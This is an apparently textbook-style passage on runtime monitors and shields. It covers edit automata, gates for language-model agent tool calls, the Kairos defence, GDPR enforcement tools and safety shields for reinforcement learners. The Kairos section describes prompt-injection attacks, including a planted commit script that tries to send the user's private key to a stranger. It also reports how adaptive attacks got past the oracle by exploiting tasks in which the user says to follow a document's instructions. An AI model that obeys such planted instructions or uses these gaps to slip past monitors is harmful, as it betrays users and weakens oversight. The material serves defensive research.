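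Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant trace comply, and once a trace has a bad prefix, neither that prefix nor any extension of it complies. Some liveness properties are also renewal properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by holding back every action until the audit. Rules about transactions are renewal properties too, though most are not safety properties, since a half-finished transaction breaks the rule but can still be completed, or liveness properties, since some mistakes within a transaction can never be repaired.

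Small changes to a policy can take it out of the class. Suppose each confirmation must carry the number of the payment it confirms, and consider the infinite trace

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the trace complies. But a payment is always outstanding after the first step, so no prefix except the empty one complies, and the monitor would hold every action forever. Ligatti and colleagues show that the same problem arises when a program opens and closes as few as two resources. The policy that a program must terminate is not a renewal property either, for the opposite reason. Every finite trace complies with it, so the monitor releases each action at once and never stops a program that runs forever.

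Edit automata can enforce slightly more than the renewal properties. Suppose that at some point in a run there is only one compliant way to continue, and the monitor can compute it. The monitor can then ignore the target and output that continuation itself, even if the trace never again passes through a compliant prefix. Ligatti and colleagues include this case in their exact characterization but think it adds little.

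### What the extra power depends on

A monitor can enforce the additional policies only because it may delay its output. Bauer and colleagues proved this by studying precise enforcement, which allows no delay on compliant traces. If the target can propose any sequence of actions, an edit automaton limited to precise enforcement can enforce only safety properties, as is true of a monitor that can only stop the target.

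An automaton that can insert actions but must leave compliant traces unchanged can enforce only safety properties. The proof considers only finite traces. If P is not a safety property, there is a trace τ outside P with a continuation τσ inside P. If the monitor passes on the last action of τ, the target may stop there, and the output τ violates the policy. If the monitor does anything else at that point, the target may go on to propose σ, and the monitor has then altered a compliant trace.

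Knowing something about the target program can help a monitor enforce a policy. Suppose the owner modifies every program to emit a special stop action when it ends, and adds a timeout that triggers the same action if the program hangs. The monitor can then pass on the last action of τ, because it will receive the stop action if nothing more is coming. If the program stops while it still holds a resource, the monitor inserts the missing release. Bauer and colleagues conclude that edit automata should be combined with prior analysis or modification of the program.

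Another option is to give up transparency. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, customers at a market take and pay for apples, in either order. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment but lets the customer keep browsing. Once the customer takes the matching number of apples, the monitor outputs both actions together. If a customer takes apples and does not pay immediately, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the sale. No partial purchase reaches the market, but the monitor reorders the actions in some compliant traces and cancels the sale in others.

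Edit automata are also harder to combine than monitors that only stop the target. If two of them run in series, the second may insert an action that the first one's policy forbids. Bauer and colleagues note that this cannot happen if the two automata handle separate sets of actions, but otherwise someone has to check for such conflicts.

### Actions that cannot wait

A monitor can delay an action only if the target program can continue without the action's effects in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot hold back a message until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply comes until the message is sent. Actions that depend on the time are also hard to delay, because their effects may be different later. A monitor also cannot insert every action. For example, it cannot insert a document that someone has to sign if it lacks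 that person's private key.

Many tool calls of language-model agents are like the email, because the agent needs the result to choose its next step or because the effect is irreversible. Ray therefore studies a *gate*, which must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect and cannot postpone the decision. Actions carry data, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer, so there can be infinitely many of them. The gate's state consists of a finite control part, a fixed number of registers that store data, and counters, including one for each key (a recipient, for example). The gate can also query a fixed list of external yes-or-no facts, such as whether a message contains personal data. The theorem assumes these answers are correct.

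Call a finite trace a *good prefix* if some continuation of it complies with the policy. Ray's Theorem 1 states that, for a policy that allows at least one trace, a gate of this kind can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- an automaton of the same kind can recognize its good prefixes.

If both conditions hold, the gate runs that automaton and blocks every action that would lead to a bad prefix, as a security automaton does.

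For the other direction, suppose that a sound and transparent gate exists but the policy is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite trace x has no bad prefix, so for every n there is a compliant trace zₙ that begins with the same n actions as x. Suppose the target proposes x. When the n-th action arrives, the gate has received the same actions as if the target were proposing zₙ. Transparency requires the gate to allow all of zₙ, so it allows the n-th action. This holds for every n, so the gate allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. For example, if the policy is "only finitely many messages", x can be an endless series of messages and zₙ a trace that stops sending after n messages.

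The last step is to construct an automaton for the good prefixes from the gate. This automaton runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace at the first action the gate does not allow.

Schneider arrived at safety properties by considering what information a monitor has when it stops a run. Ray's proof assumes only that the monitor is sound, is transparent and decides immediately, so it also covers gates that replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Ray also shows that choosing at random doesn't expand the set of enforceable policies. Without the restriction to registers and counters, the enforceable policies are the safety properties whose good prefixes an algorithm can recognize.

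Proposition 1 in the same paper uses the payment policy to compare gates with edit automata. A gate must allow "pay", since otherwise it would alter the compliant trace "pay, confirm". If no confirmation follows, the payment has already been made. An edit automaton can enforce the policy because it can hold the payment in its buffer until the confirmation arrives, so gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. An owner whose payments are irreversible can still require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property.

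### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A typing mistake in a policy can produce a rule whose condition never holds, so the rule never blocks an action. The policy's writer may therefore want to check whether the policy forbids anything at all. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no algorithm can do this for every policy if the policy language includes two counters that rules can increase, decrease and compare with zero.

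The proof uses two-counter machines, a very simple kind of computer. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero and, if it isn't, subtracts one. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine will halt. Ray turns each machine into a policy over two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each tick executes one instruction, and the policy forbids the tick on which the machine would halt. "Safe" switches the machine off permanently. The policy forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether a policy forbids anything could also solve the halting problem.

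Only the question about all possible future runs is undecidable. The policy is still easy to enforce, because at each tick the gate executes one instruction and checks whether the machine has reached its halting state.

Ray's Theorem 7 describes a more restricted language in which an algorithm can decide whether a policy can ever fire. Counters may only go up, a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient may not use another recipient's counter. The check is then in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the time needed may still grow exponentially.

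Two simplifications make this possible. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 1,000 dollars, in whole dollars, to any one recipient.

- All totals above 1,000 are equivalent, because the counter never comes down again. The analysis needs only the values from 0 to 1,000 and one more that stands for "over the limit".
- If some run breaks the limit for one recipient, it still does so after one deletes all transfers to other recipients. The analysis therefore has to follow only a single recipient, however many the agent may pay.

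The language can also express a daily limit if a trusted clock attaches the date to every transfer. The gate then keeps one counter for each pair of recipient and date, so a new day starts a new counter and no rule has to reset an old one. Ray shows that the language can also express rules that require an agent to authenticate before it gets access, or that forbid it from sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. The restrictions on comparisons are needed because rules that compare counters with each other can make the question undecidable again, even if no counter ever goes down.

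### Kairos, an edit automaton for agents

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of withholding actions to agents that write and run code. In its example, an agent sets up a software project by following an online guide, which includes installing a script that runs before every commit. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but an attacker could have written this one. A monitor that has to decide immediately must either break legitimate set-ups or let the attacker's script in. Kairos holds the script back and lets the agent continue. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos blocks the transfer, then discards the script.

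The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its file operations and network requests pass through the monitor. Kairos holds an action in different ways depending on what the action does.

| Action | What happens while the decision is open |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the project | Kairos makes the change in a copy that only the agent sees |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Kairos keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
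| Fetching a page or other content | Kairos cannot hold the request, because the agent needs the content, so it decides before sending |

The last row is the email problem again, and for these requests Kairos is only a gate.

Kairos makes most decisions by applying a written policy. It refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or an address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a separate language model in the experiments. The oracle receives the user's task and the trace so far. It can release or refuse a deferred action but cannot overturn a refusal by the policy.

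Hempel and colleagues describe Kairos in terms of edit automata and point out that a monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later enforces strictly more properties than one that cannot. Kairos differs from the theory in two ways. The renewal theorem requires an algorithm that correctly decides whether a finite trace complies, whereas Kairos's oracle can be wrong. Kairos may also release actions in a different order from the one the agent proposed. Hempel and colleagues guarantee, for any agent and any oracle, that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine before the monitor releases it and that refused actions never do. This assumes that the agent has no other channel to the outside. Hempel and colleagues can only measure whether Kairos releases the right actions.

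The main test of Kairos used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in content that the agent reads. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was both the agent and the oracle. The strict monitor in the table uses the same policy but refuses everything that Kairos would defer.

| | No defence | Strict monitor | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
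| Successful attacks | 47.0% | about the same as Kairos | 2.7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 82.7% | 42.7% | 85.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 59.8% | 34.7% | 69.5% |

The policy alone therefore stops nearly all attacks, and deferral and the oracle together restore the useful work it would otherwise block. The strict monitor has neither, so the comparison does not show how well an oracle would do if it had to decide immediately. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of the actions by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused only one. Under attack, Kairos completes more tasks than the undefended agent because an agent that follows planted instructions often abandons the user's task. Kairos instead notifies the agent that the action was refused and instructs it to continue.

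In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful ones exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, because the oracle then treated those instructions as the user's own. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, so one who knows how the oracle decides might succeed more often.

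The benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so these results come from an adapter that passes tool calls to Kairos's decision code. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They measured the real file and network channels separately and found an overhead of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7% in runs without an attack and by 33.6% under attack.

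Holding actions back interferes more with long tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often needed the real result of an action that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%. Kairos can undo a held change to a file, but it has no access to the agent's memory, so an agent whose action it refuses may have planned several steps that depend on a reply it never received.

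## Actions the monitor can see but not stop

In one step of the soundness proof for security automata, the monitor blocks any action that has no transition. This assumes the monitor can block every action it observes. But some actions happen whatever the monitor does, and then it may be unable to enforce a safety property even though it detects every violation immediately.

### Deadlines in seconds and deadlines in steps

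Schneider's availability rule with a waiting limit in seconds is a safety property of this kind. To check the rule, a security automaton must receive an input whenever the clock advances. Once the limit has passed, the automaton has no transition for the next clock input, but terminating the target does not stop the clock from producing that input.

If the limit is a number of execution steps, the monitor can enforce the rule by terminating the target before it exceeds the limit. The person waiting still doesn't get the resource, but the trace complies with the policy.

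### Controllable and observable-only actions

Basin and colleagues developed this remark into a general theory. They divide the set of actions Σ into *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent, and a set O of *observable-only* actions, which it can see but not prevent. Σ excludes actions the monitor never sees, so a policy over Σ cannot mention them.

Clock ticks are observable-only. An administrator's decisions to grant or revoke users' roles are also observable-only for many monitors. A monitor can still use what it observes to enforce some policies. It can prevent anyone without a certain role from opening a file, because it can block the attempt. But it cannot guarantee that nobody without the role has a file open, because the administrator may revoke a user's role while that user has the file open.

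The theory also uses a *trace universe* U, the set of traces that can occur, which contains every prefix of each of its traces. In the main example of Basin and colleagues, U consists of all infinite traces with infinitely many clock ticks, together with their finite prefixes. This excludes traces in which infinitely many things happen between two ticks.

The monitor only has to enforce the policy on traces in U, so an assumption about the environment can make the policy enforceable. If we assume that a server always delivers on time, U contains no late deliveries, and the monitor doesn't need to act to enforce punctual delivery. The guarantee then depends on the server delivering on time.

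A policy P is a *(U,O)-safety property* if

for every σ ∈ U with σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢ does not end in an action from O, and σᵢτ ∉ P ∩ U for every continuation τ.

In words, every violating trace has a bad prefix that does not end in an observable-only action. If O is empty and U contains all traces, this is the ordinary definition of a safety property.

The definition is easier to apply in terms of good prefixes, here the finite traces with a (possibly empty) continuation in P ∩ U. P is a (U,O)-safety property exactly when

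- every trace in U that violates P has a bad prefix, and
- whenever t is a good prefix, a is observable-only and the trace ta can occur, ta is also a good prefix.

The new requirement is that an observable-only action must never turn a good prefix into a bad one. This requirement applies even if a controllable action could follow, because U also contains the trace that stops immediately after the observable-only action, and that trace has no bad prefix of the required kind.

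### Which policies remain enforceable

Basin and colleagues define enforcement in terms of a checking program, formally a Turing machine, that reads the trace so far and the next action, then accepts or rejects. The program must always reach an answer, must accept the empty trace, and must accept every observable-only action that follows an accepted trace, since rejecting it would have no effect. Soundness and transparency together require that a trace in U belongs to P exactly when the program accepts all of its finite prefixes.

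Their Theorem 7 assumes that an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is in U. It states that P is enforceable in this sense if and only if

1. P is a (U,O)-safety property,
2. an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix, and
3. P contains the empty trace.

Suppose the three conditions hold. Let the checking program accept exactly the good prefixes, which is possible by condition 2. It accepts the empty trace by condition 3. By condition 1, it accepts any observable-only action that follows a good prefix. Condition 1 also ensures that a trace in U with only good prefixes is in P, so the program is sound. The program is transparent because every finite prefix of a trace in P ∩ U is good.

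For the other direction, suppose a suitable program exists, and let σ be a trace in U that violates P. By soundness, the program rejects some prefix of σ. Let σᵢ be the shortest rejected prefix. It cannot end in an observable-only action, because the program must accept those. No continuation of σᵢ is in P ∩ U, because by transparency the program accepts every prefix of a trace in P ∩ U. So σᵢ is a bad prefix of the required kind, which proves condition 1. An algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix by checking that it is in U and then running the program on its prefixes, from shortest to longest, until the program rejects one or accepts them all. This proves condition 2. Condition 3 holds because the program accepts the empty trace.

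If every trace can occur and the monitor can prevent every action, the theorem gives the same class of policies that Ligatti and colleagues found for monitors that can only terminate the target.

### Logins after a failure

Basin and colleagues apply the theorem to two policies over the actions "tick", "fail", "login", "request" and "deliver". The system sends a tick after each unit of time. Ticks and failures are observable-only, and the other actions are controllable.

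The login policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. Three ticks after a failure do not guarantee that three time units have passed, because the failure may have happened just before the first tick. The formal policy therefore forbids a login until four ticks have occurred since the latest failure.

A monitor for this policy needs a counter that goes from 0 to 4. It starts at 4, a failure resets it to 0, and each tick adds 1 until it reaches 4 again. The monitor allows a login only when the counter is at 4. In this example, the monitor refuses forbidden logins and lets the system continue.

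| Action | Counter before | Monitor's response | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| login | 4 | allows it | 4 |
| fail | 4 | records it | 0 |
| tick | 0 | records it | 1 |
| login | 1 | blocks it | 1 |
| tick | 1 | records it | 2 |
| tick | 2 | records it | 3 |
| login | 3 | blocks it | 3 |
| tick | 3 | records it | 4 |
| login | 4 | allows it | 4 |

The monitor cannot prevent failures or ticks, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can violate the policy. The login policy is therefore a (U,O)-safety property.

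### Deliveries after a request

The delivery policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops first. A trace violates the policy once four ticks have followed a request without a delivery. The policy is also a safety property in the ordinary sense, because a late delivery does not undo the violation.

Consider the trace

request, tick, tick, tick.

It complies with the policy, because the delivery may still arrive before the next tick. A transparent monitor must therefore allow it. If the next action is another tick, the trace becomes

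request, tick, tick, tick, tick,

which violates the policy. The monitor has to accept the last tick because ticks are observable-only. So no monitor can be both sound and transparent for this policy. The delivery policy is not a (U,O)-safety property, because an observable-only action turns a good prefix into a bad one.

Deliveries are controllable, but this does not help, because the monitor can only prevent them, not cause them. The monitor also cannot switch the system off between the third and fourth ticks, because in this model it can terminate the system only when it intercepts a controllable action. Even if it could, doing so would cut off compliant traces in which the delivery comes just after the third tick.

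A monitor can soundly enforce the delivery policy by blocking every request, since no deadline can then be missed. This amounts to enforcing the stricter policy "no requests". Every violation of that policy ends in a request, which the monitor can control. But the monitor is then not transparent, because it also blocks the compliant trace "request, tick, deliver".

Here, a monitor that can only refuse actions must refuse every request, because if it allows even one, four ticks may pass without a delivery. In other cases, the monitor may be able to wait longer before it intervenes, but finding the last safe moment requires solving a game against the environment, as the designers of shields do.

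### Checking a policy before using it

A policy's owner can find such problems in advance. The table gives a security automaton for the delivery policy. Its state is "idle" when no request is waiting. Otherwise, its state is a number from 0 to 3 that counts the ticks since the oldest waiting request was made.

| State | request | deliver | tick | fail or login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | move to 0 | stay | stay | stay |
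| 0 | stay | move to idle | move to 1 | stay |
| 1 | stay | move to idle | move to 2 | stay |
| 2 | stay | move to idle | move to 3 | stay |
| 3 | stay | move to idle | no transition | stay |

If all actions were controllable, the existence of this automaton would show that the policy is enforceable. With observable-only actions, the owner also has to check where the missing transitions are. The method for an automaton with at most one transition per state and action is to

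1. delete every state that the automaton cannot reach or from which no compliant continuation is possible, and
2. look for a remaining state in which an observable-only action can occur but has no transition to another remaining state.

If such a state exists, the policy is not enforceable. Here the missing transition is for a tick in state 3. The automaton for the login policy has five states, one for each value of the counter. Ticks and failures have a transition in every state, and the only missing transitions are for logins.

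The check is harder if the automaton can have several transitions from one state for the same action, because it may then have to track exponentially many sets of possible states. Policies written as logical formulas must first be translated into automata, which can be larger than the formulas. Basin and colleagues determined how hard the check is for four ways of writing a policy.

| Form of the policy | Difficulty of deciding whether it is enforceable |
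|---|---|
| Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic without time limits | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | Undecidable |

Temporal logic is a language for statements such as "every request is eventually followed by a delivery". A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount. Time limits make the problem harder because a short formula can specify a long limit. A limit of one million ticks takes only seven digits to write, but translating it into logic without time limits expands it into about a million steps.

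A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, an unlimited store in which it can read and remove only the most recent item. Basin and colleagues use one for the policy that a system must respond to a failure by undoing all its actions in reverse order before it continues. The automaton puts each action on the stack and removes it when the system undoes it. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if failures are observable-only, because the system may carry out two actions, fail, undo one of them and then fail again before undoing the other.

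This policy is easy to analyse, but no algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy defined by a pushdown automaton. Let A be any automaton, and let P contain the finite traces that A accepts, the empty trace and all infinite traces. Every finite trace then has a continuation in P, so there are no bad prefixes. P can therefore be a safety property only if it contains every trace, which means that A accepts every non-empty finite trace. An algorithm that decides enforceability could thus decide whether A accepts all of these traces, a question that is undecidable for pushdown automata and PSPACE-complete for finite ones. The argument works even if all actions are controllable.

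In these results, the owner checks the policy once, before the monitor starts. If the policy passes, the same automata serve as the monitor. The monitor tracks the possible current states and removes those from which no compliant continuation exists. For a policy with time limits, it also stores the time of the last action and, when the next action arrives, advances the automaton by the number of ticks that have passed.

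### Monitors that act before a deadline

The delivery policy becomes enforceable if the monitor can make the system deliver. The monitor then waits for three ticks and, if nothing has been delivered, causes a delivery before the fourth. *In the Nick of Time* (2016) introduced this kind of *proactive enforcement* for policies with time limits. The method computes from the policy which of the system's existing actions to cause, so the policy's author doesn't have to specify remedies. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) show how an algorithm can decide whether such a monitor exists and construct it, for finite automata and for a graphical notation for business processes.

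Being able to cause actions helps even a monitor that responds only when the system does something. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), use the example of doors that a monitor can close or keep closed but cannot hold open. The monitor can detect knocks but not prevent them, so it cannot enforce the rule that nobody ever knocks, even though this is a safety property. But it can enforce the rule that a door must be closed whenever someone knocks, by closing the door at the moment of the knock.

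Hublet and colleagues study policies that can refer to data such as a door number, which makes it undecidable whether a policy is enforceable. However, they identify a restricted form of policy that a program can recognize and that guarantees enforceability. Every enforceable policy of the kind they study has an equivalent in this form, though somebody may have to find the equivalent by hand.

A monitor that acts only when the system reports an event can miss a deadline if no event occurs for a long time. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the monitor issue commands before each clock tick. One of its example policies requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The request arrives on day 10, and the system reports nothing more until day 50, after the deadline has passed.

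| Day | Days left to delete the data | Monitor's command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | none |
| 11 | 29 | none |
| 39 | 1 | none |
| 40 | 0 | delete the data |

The monitor waits until the last day so that it leaves the trace unchanged if the system deletes the data on its own. It must also be fast enough that the system's processing, two message transmissions and the monitor's own response together take less than the time between two ticks, even in the worst case.

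Proactive monitors can enforce some safety properties that are not (U,O)-safety properties. Hublet and colleagues prove that they can enforce only safety properties if they must be transparent. Without transparency, they can also enforce some non-safety policies, such as the rule that a company must eventually delete all the data it collects. This rule has no deadline and so no bad prefixes. The monitor can enforce it by imposing a deadline, but will then sometimes delete data earlier than the policy requires.

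The monitoring tool WhyEnf was tested on seven policies based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It could prevent the use of data, and it could cause data to be deleted and notifications to be sent to users and other companies. It could enforce six of the policies, five of them transparently. It could not enforce a rule that the company must eventually use all the data it collects, because it could neither prevent collection nor cause use.

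The test replayed a log of 5,630 events over 515 days from a real system. WhyEnf met its time limits for all six policies even when the log was replayed 400,000 times faster than real time. Its longest response took 96 milliseconds. Hublet and colleagues had no access to the system, so the test did not include the time the system would need to carry out commands or exchange messages with the monitor.

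*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, EnfGuard, which runs up to 30 times faster than earlier tools and can handle 1,000 to 10,000 events per second on some policies. It also extends the policy language to include calculations, such as counting server restarts in a data centre. Calculations can create endless chains, in which each action the monitor causes requires it to cause another. For example, under the rule "whenever A happens with the number x, A must also happen with x + 1", a single A event would require the monitor to cause infinitely many more. EnfGuard checks policies before running them and rejects those that could start such a chain.

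The owner also has to decide which actions the monitor may cause, and the logic alone does not determine this. Suppose a policy allows a company to use personal data only if the user has consented. A monitor can enforce it by blocking any use without consent. If the monitor could cause consent events, it could comply by recording consent each time the company used the data. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* that this would defeat the purpose of asking for consent, so they make consent observable-only.

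## Computing a shield for a reinforcement learner

A security automaton intervenes at the action that would complete a violation. This works for messages, because a blocked message never leaves the computer. But a moving car keeps rolling no matter which action the monitor blocks, so intervening at that point can be too late. A shield therefore has to intervene earlier, and its designer works out how much earlier in advance.

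### Braking before a wall

Suppose a learner drives a car towards a wall. The state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v, both whole numbers. At each step the learner changes v by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it at least 0, and then d falls by the new v. The car crashes if d falls below 0, and the policy is that the car never crashes.

At d = 5 and v = 2, none of the three actions causes an immediate crash. Braking leads to d = 4 and v = 1, keeping the speed leads to d = 3 and v = 2, and accelerating leads to d = 2 and v = 3. A monitor that checks only the next step would allow all three. But after accelerating, the car can no longer avoid the wall. Even if it brakes at every step, it reaches d = 0 with v = 2 and then d = −1 with v = 1.

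The *winning region* is the set of states from which some choice of actions satisfies the policy forever, whatever the environment does. The computation starts with all states in which the car has not crashed. Each round removes every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a state already removed, and the computation ends when a round removes nothing. In this example, only braking needs to be checked, because it leaves the car slower and farther from the wall than any other action. The table gives the smallest distance from the wall that is in the winning region at each speed, for a car with a top speed of 4.

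| Speed v | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The state d = 2, v = 3 remains after the first round, because braking leads to d = 0, v = 2, which is not a crash. But the first round removes d = 0, v = 2, so the second round removes d = 2, v = 3. A fourth round would change nothing.

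The last column follows a formula. A car that brakes at every step from speed v covers a distance of

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

before it stops, and no other choice of actions covers less. The winning region therefore consists of the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The shield allows an action if it leads to a state in this region. If w is the new speed, the new distance is d − w, so the condition is d − w ≥ w(w − 1)/2, which simplifies to d ≥ w(w + 1)/2. At d = 5, speeds 1 and 2 satisfy the condition, but speed 3 would need a distance of at least 6.

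The next table shows a learner that requests acceleration at every step, starting from d = 10 and v = 0. Each monitor replaces a rejected request with the highest speed it allows.

| Step | Monitor that checks only the next step | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v = 1, d = 9 | v = 1, d = 9 |
| 2 | v = 2, d = 7 | v = 2, d = 7 |
| 3 | v = 3, d = 4 | v = 3, d = 4 |
| 4 | v = 4, d = 0 | v = 2, d = 2 |
| 5 | crash, whatever the action | v = 1, d = 1 |
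| 6 | | v = 1, d = 0 |
| 7 | | v = 0, d = 0 |

### Safety games

The car's present state and action determine its next state. Most environments are less predictable, so the shield has to account for every possible outcome. Computer scientists treat this as a *safety game* between the environment and the system, which the system wins if play never reaches an unsafe state.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a reinforcement learner in five steps.

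1. Write the policy as an automaton that reads the observation and the action of each step and enters an error state when the trace violates the policy.
2. Write an *abstraction* of the environment. This is a second automaton, which reads the same pairs and describes what the environment may do. It must allow everything that the real environment can do, but it needs no probabilities and can omit whatever has no bearing on the policy.
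3. Combine the two automata into a game. A game state g is a pair with one state from each. In each turn the environment chooses an observation l, the system chooses an action a, and both automata move. Write δ(g, l, a) for the resulting state.
4. Compute the winning region W.
5. For each state g and observation l, store the list of actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W. This table is the shield.

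Step 4 generalizes the calculation for the car. Let W₀ be the set of safe states. Then

Wₖ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wₖ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wₖ}.

The game has finitely many states, so eventually a round removes none, and the remaining states form W. From any state outside W, the environment can force a violation, because it can produce an observation after which every action leads to an unsafe state or to one removed in an earlier round.

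The hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry, shows why the policy and the abstraction have to be combined. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. In temporal logic, with G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", the rule that a newly closed valve must stay closed for three seconds is

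G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The policy automaton has six states, which record the valve's setting and how long it has lasted. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. Their product has 600 states. Two more states, one for a policy violation and one for environment behaviour that the abstraction rules out, bring the total to 602.

The resulting shield enforces two limits that appear in neither the policy nor the abstraction. It does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve then stays open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres may flow in if nobody draws water. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres may drain during the three seconds after it closes.

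The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which has no bearing on the policy.

### Why a shielded trace stays in the winning region

The proof is another induction over steps, but it also has to show that the shield always has at least one action to allow. Let gₖ be the game state after k steps, and suppose g₀ is in W. We claim that every gₖ is in W.

Suppose gₖ is in W and the environment produces the observation l. The last round of the computation removed nothing, so at least one action a satisfies δ(gₖ, l, a) ∈ W, and the shield's list for this situation is not empty. Whatever the learner proposes, the action that runs comes from this list, so gₖ₊₁ is also in W. By induction, the play never leaves W.

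Every state in W is safe, so the policy automaton never enters its error state as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. This guarantee extends to infinite traces, as with security automata, and holds from the first step of training.

It does depend on three assumptions, each of which can fail in the braking example.

- The abstraction must be correct. The state d = 3, v = 3 is in the winning region, because a car that brakes at every step just stops in time. If the road is wet and one attempt to brake leaves the speed at 3, the car reaches d = 0 with v = 3 and crashes at the next step.
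- The initial state must be in the winning region. If someone switches the shield on at d = 2, v = 3, no action satisfies its condition.
- The shield must observe the state reliably. If a sensor reports d = 6 when the true distance is 5, the shield allows a car with v = 2 to accelerate, which takes it to the lost state d = 2, v = 3.

An overly cautious abstraction does no harm to soundness. If the designer assumes weaker brakes than the car has, the shield makes it slow down earlier than necessary. Leaving out an event that can happen is dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues count such an event as a win for the system, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction. Taken literally, their shield allows every action from then on, even though the environment has become unfamiliar. The shield described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer,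 2026) instead falls back on the actions with the lowest risk when no action in a state is safe enough.

### How little a shield has to interfere

A shield that makes the car brake at every step is also sound. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a second property, *minimal interference*, meaning the shield blocks an action only if safety requires it.

The shield blocks an action only if every shield that is sound for all environments fitting the abstraction must block it too. Suppose it blocks an action a. Then the environment has some sequence of moves after a, all permitted by the abstraction, that leads to a violation whatever the learner does. If every permitted move has a positive probability, the environment still fits the abstraction, and allowing a would make a violation possible that no later action could rule out. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves a similar result for shields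 built from the *maximally permissive* winning strategy, which allows every action that stays in the winning region.

Minimal interference is weaker than transparency. If the tank holds just over 3 litres, the shield does not let the valve close, because somebody might turn on the tap in the next three seconds. If nobody does, closing the valve would have complied with the policy, so the shield has prevented a compliant trace. As with the late deliveries, the cause is an event that the monitor can observe but not stop.

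The idea of minimal interference comes from the original work on shields, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to enforce a few critical properties on hardware circuits too complex to verify. A circuit has to produce an output at every clock tick, so a shield cannot halt it, as Schneider's monitor would, or delay its outputs, as an edit automaton would. The shield has to replace a wrong output at once, without knowing what comes next.

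In one example, Bloem and colleagues shielded a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted two bugs in the controller. In a rare situation it switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and it did not stop the farm road for emergency vehicles. The shield corrected each error by showing red to both roads for one step, and passed on every other output unchanged.

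At the first error, the shield could also have left the farm road green for another step. This would have satisfied the policy, but the controller's output had already changed to green for the highway, so the shield would have had to correct it again at the next step. How well a correction works depends on what the controller does afterwards. Bloem and colleagues call a shield *k-stabilizing* if it differs from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps after an error. If the design makes another error during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the policy but no longer limits how many corrections it makes.

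For some policies, no value of k is enough. Suppose a design must choose one of two patterns at the first step and follow it forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield then has to pick a pattern. If the design goes on to follow the other one, that single error leads the shield to overrule it at every later step.

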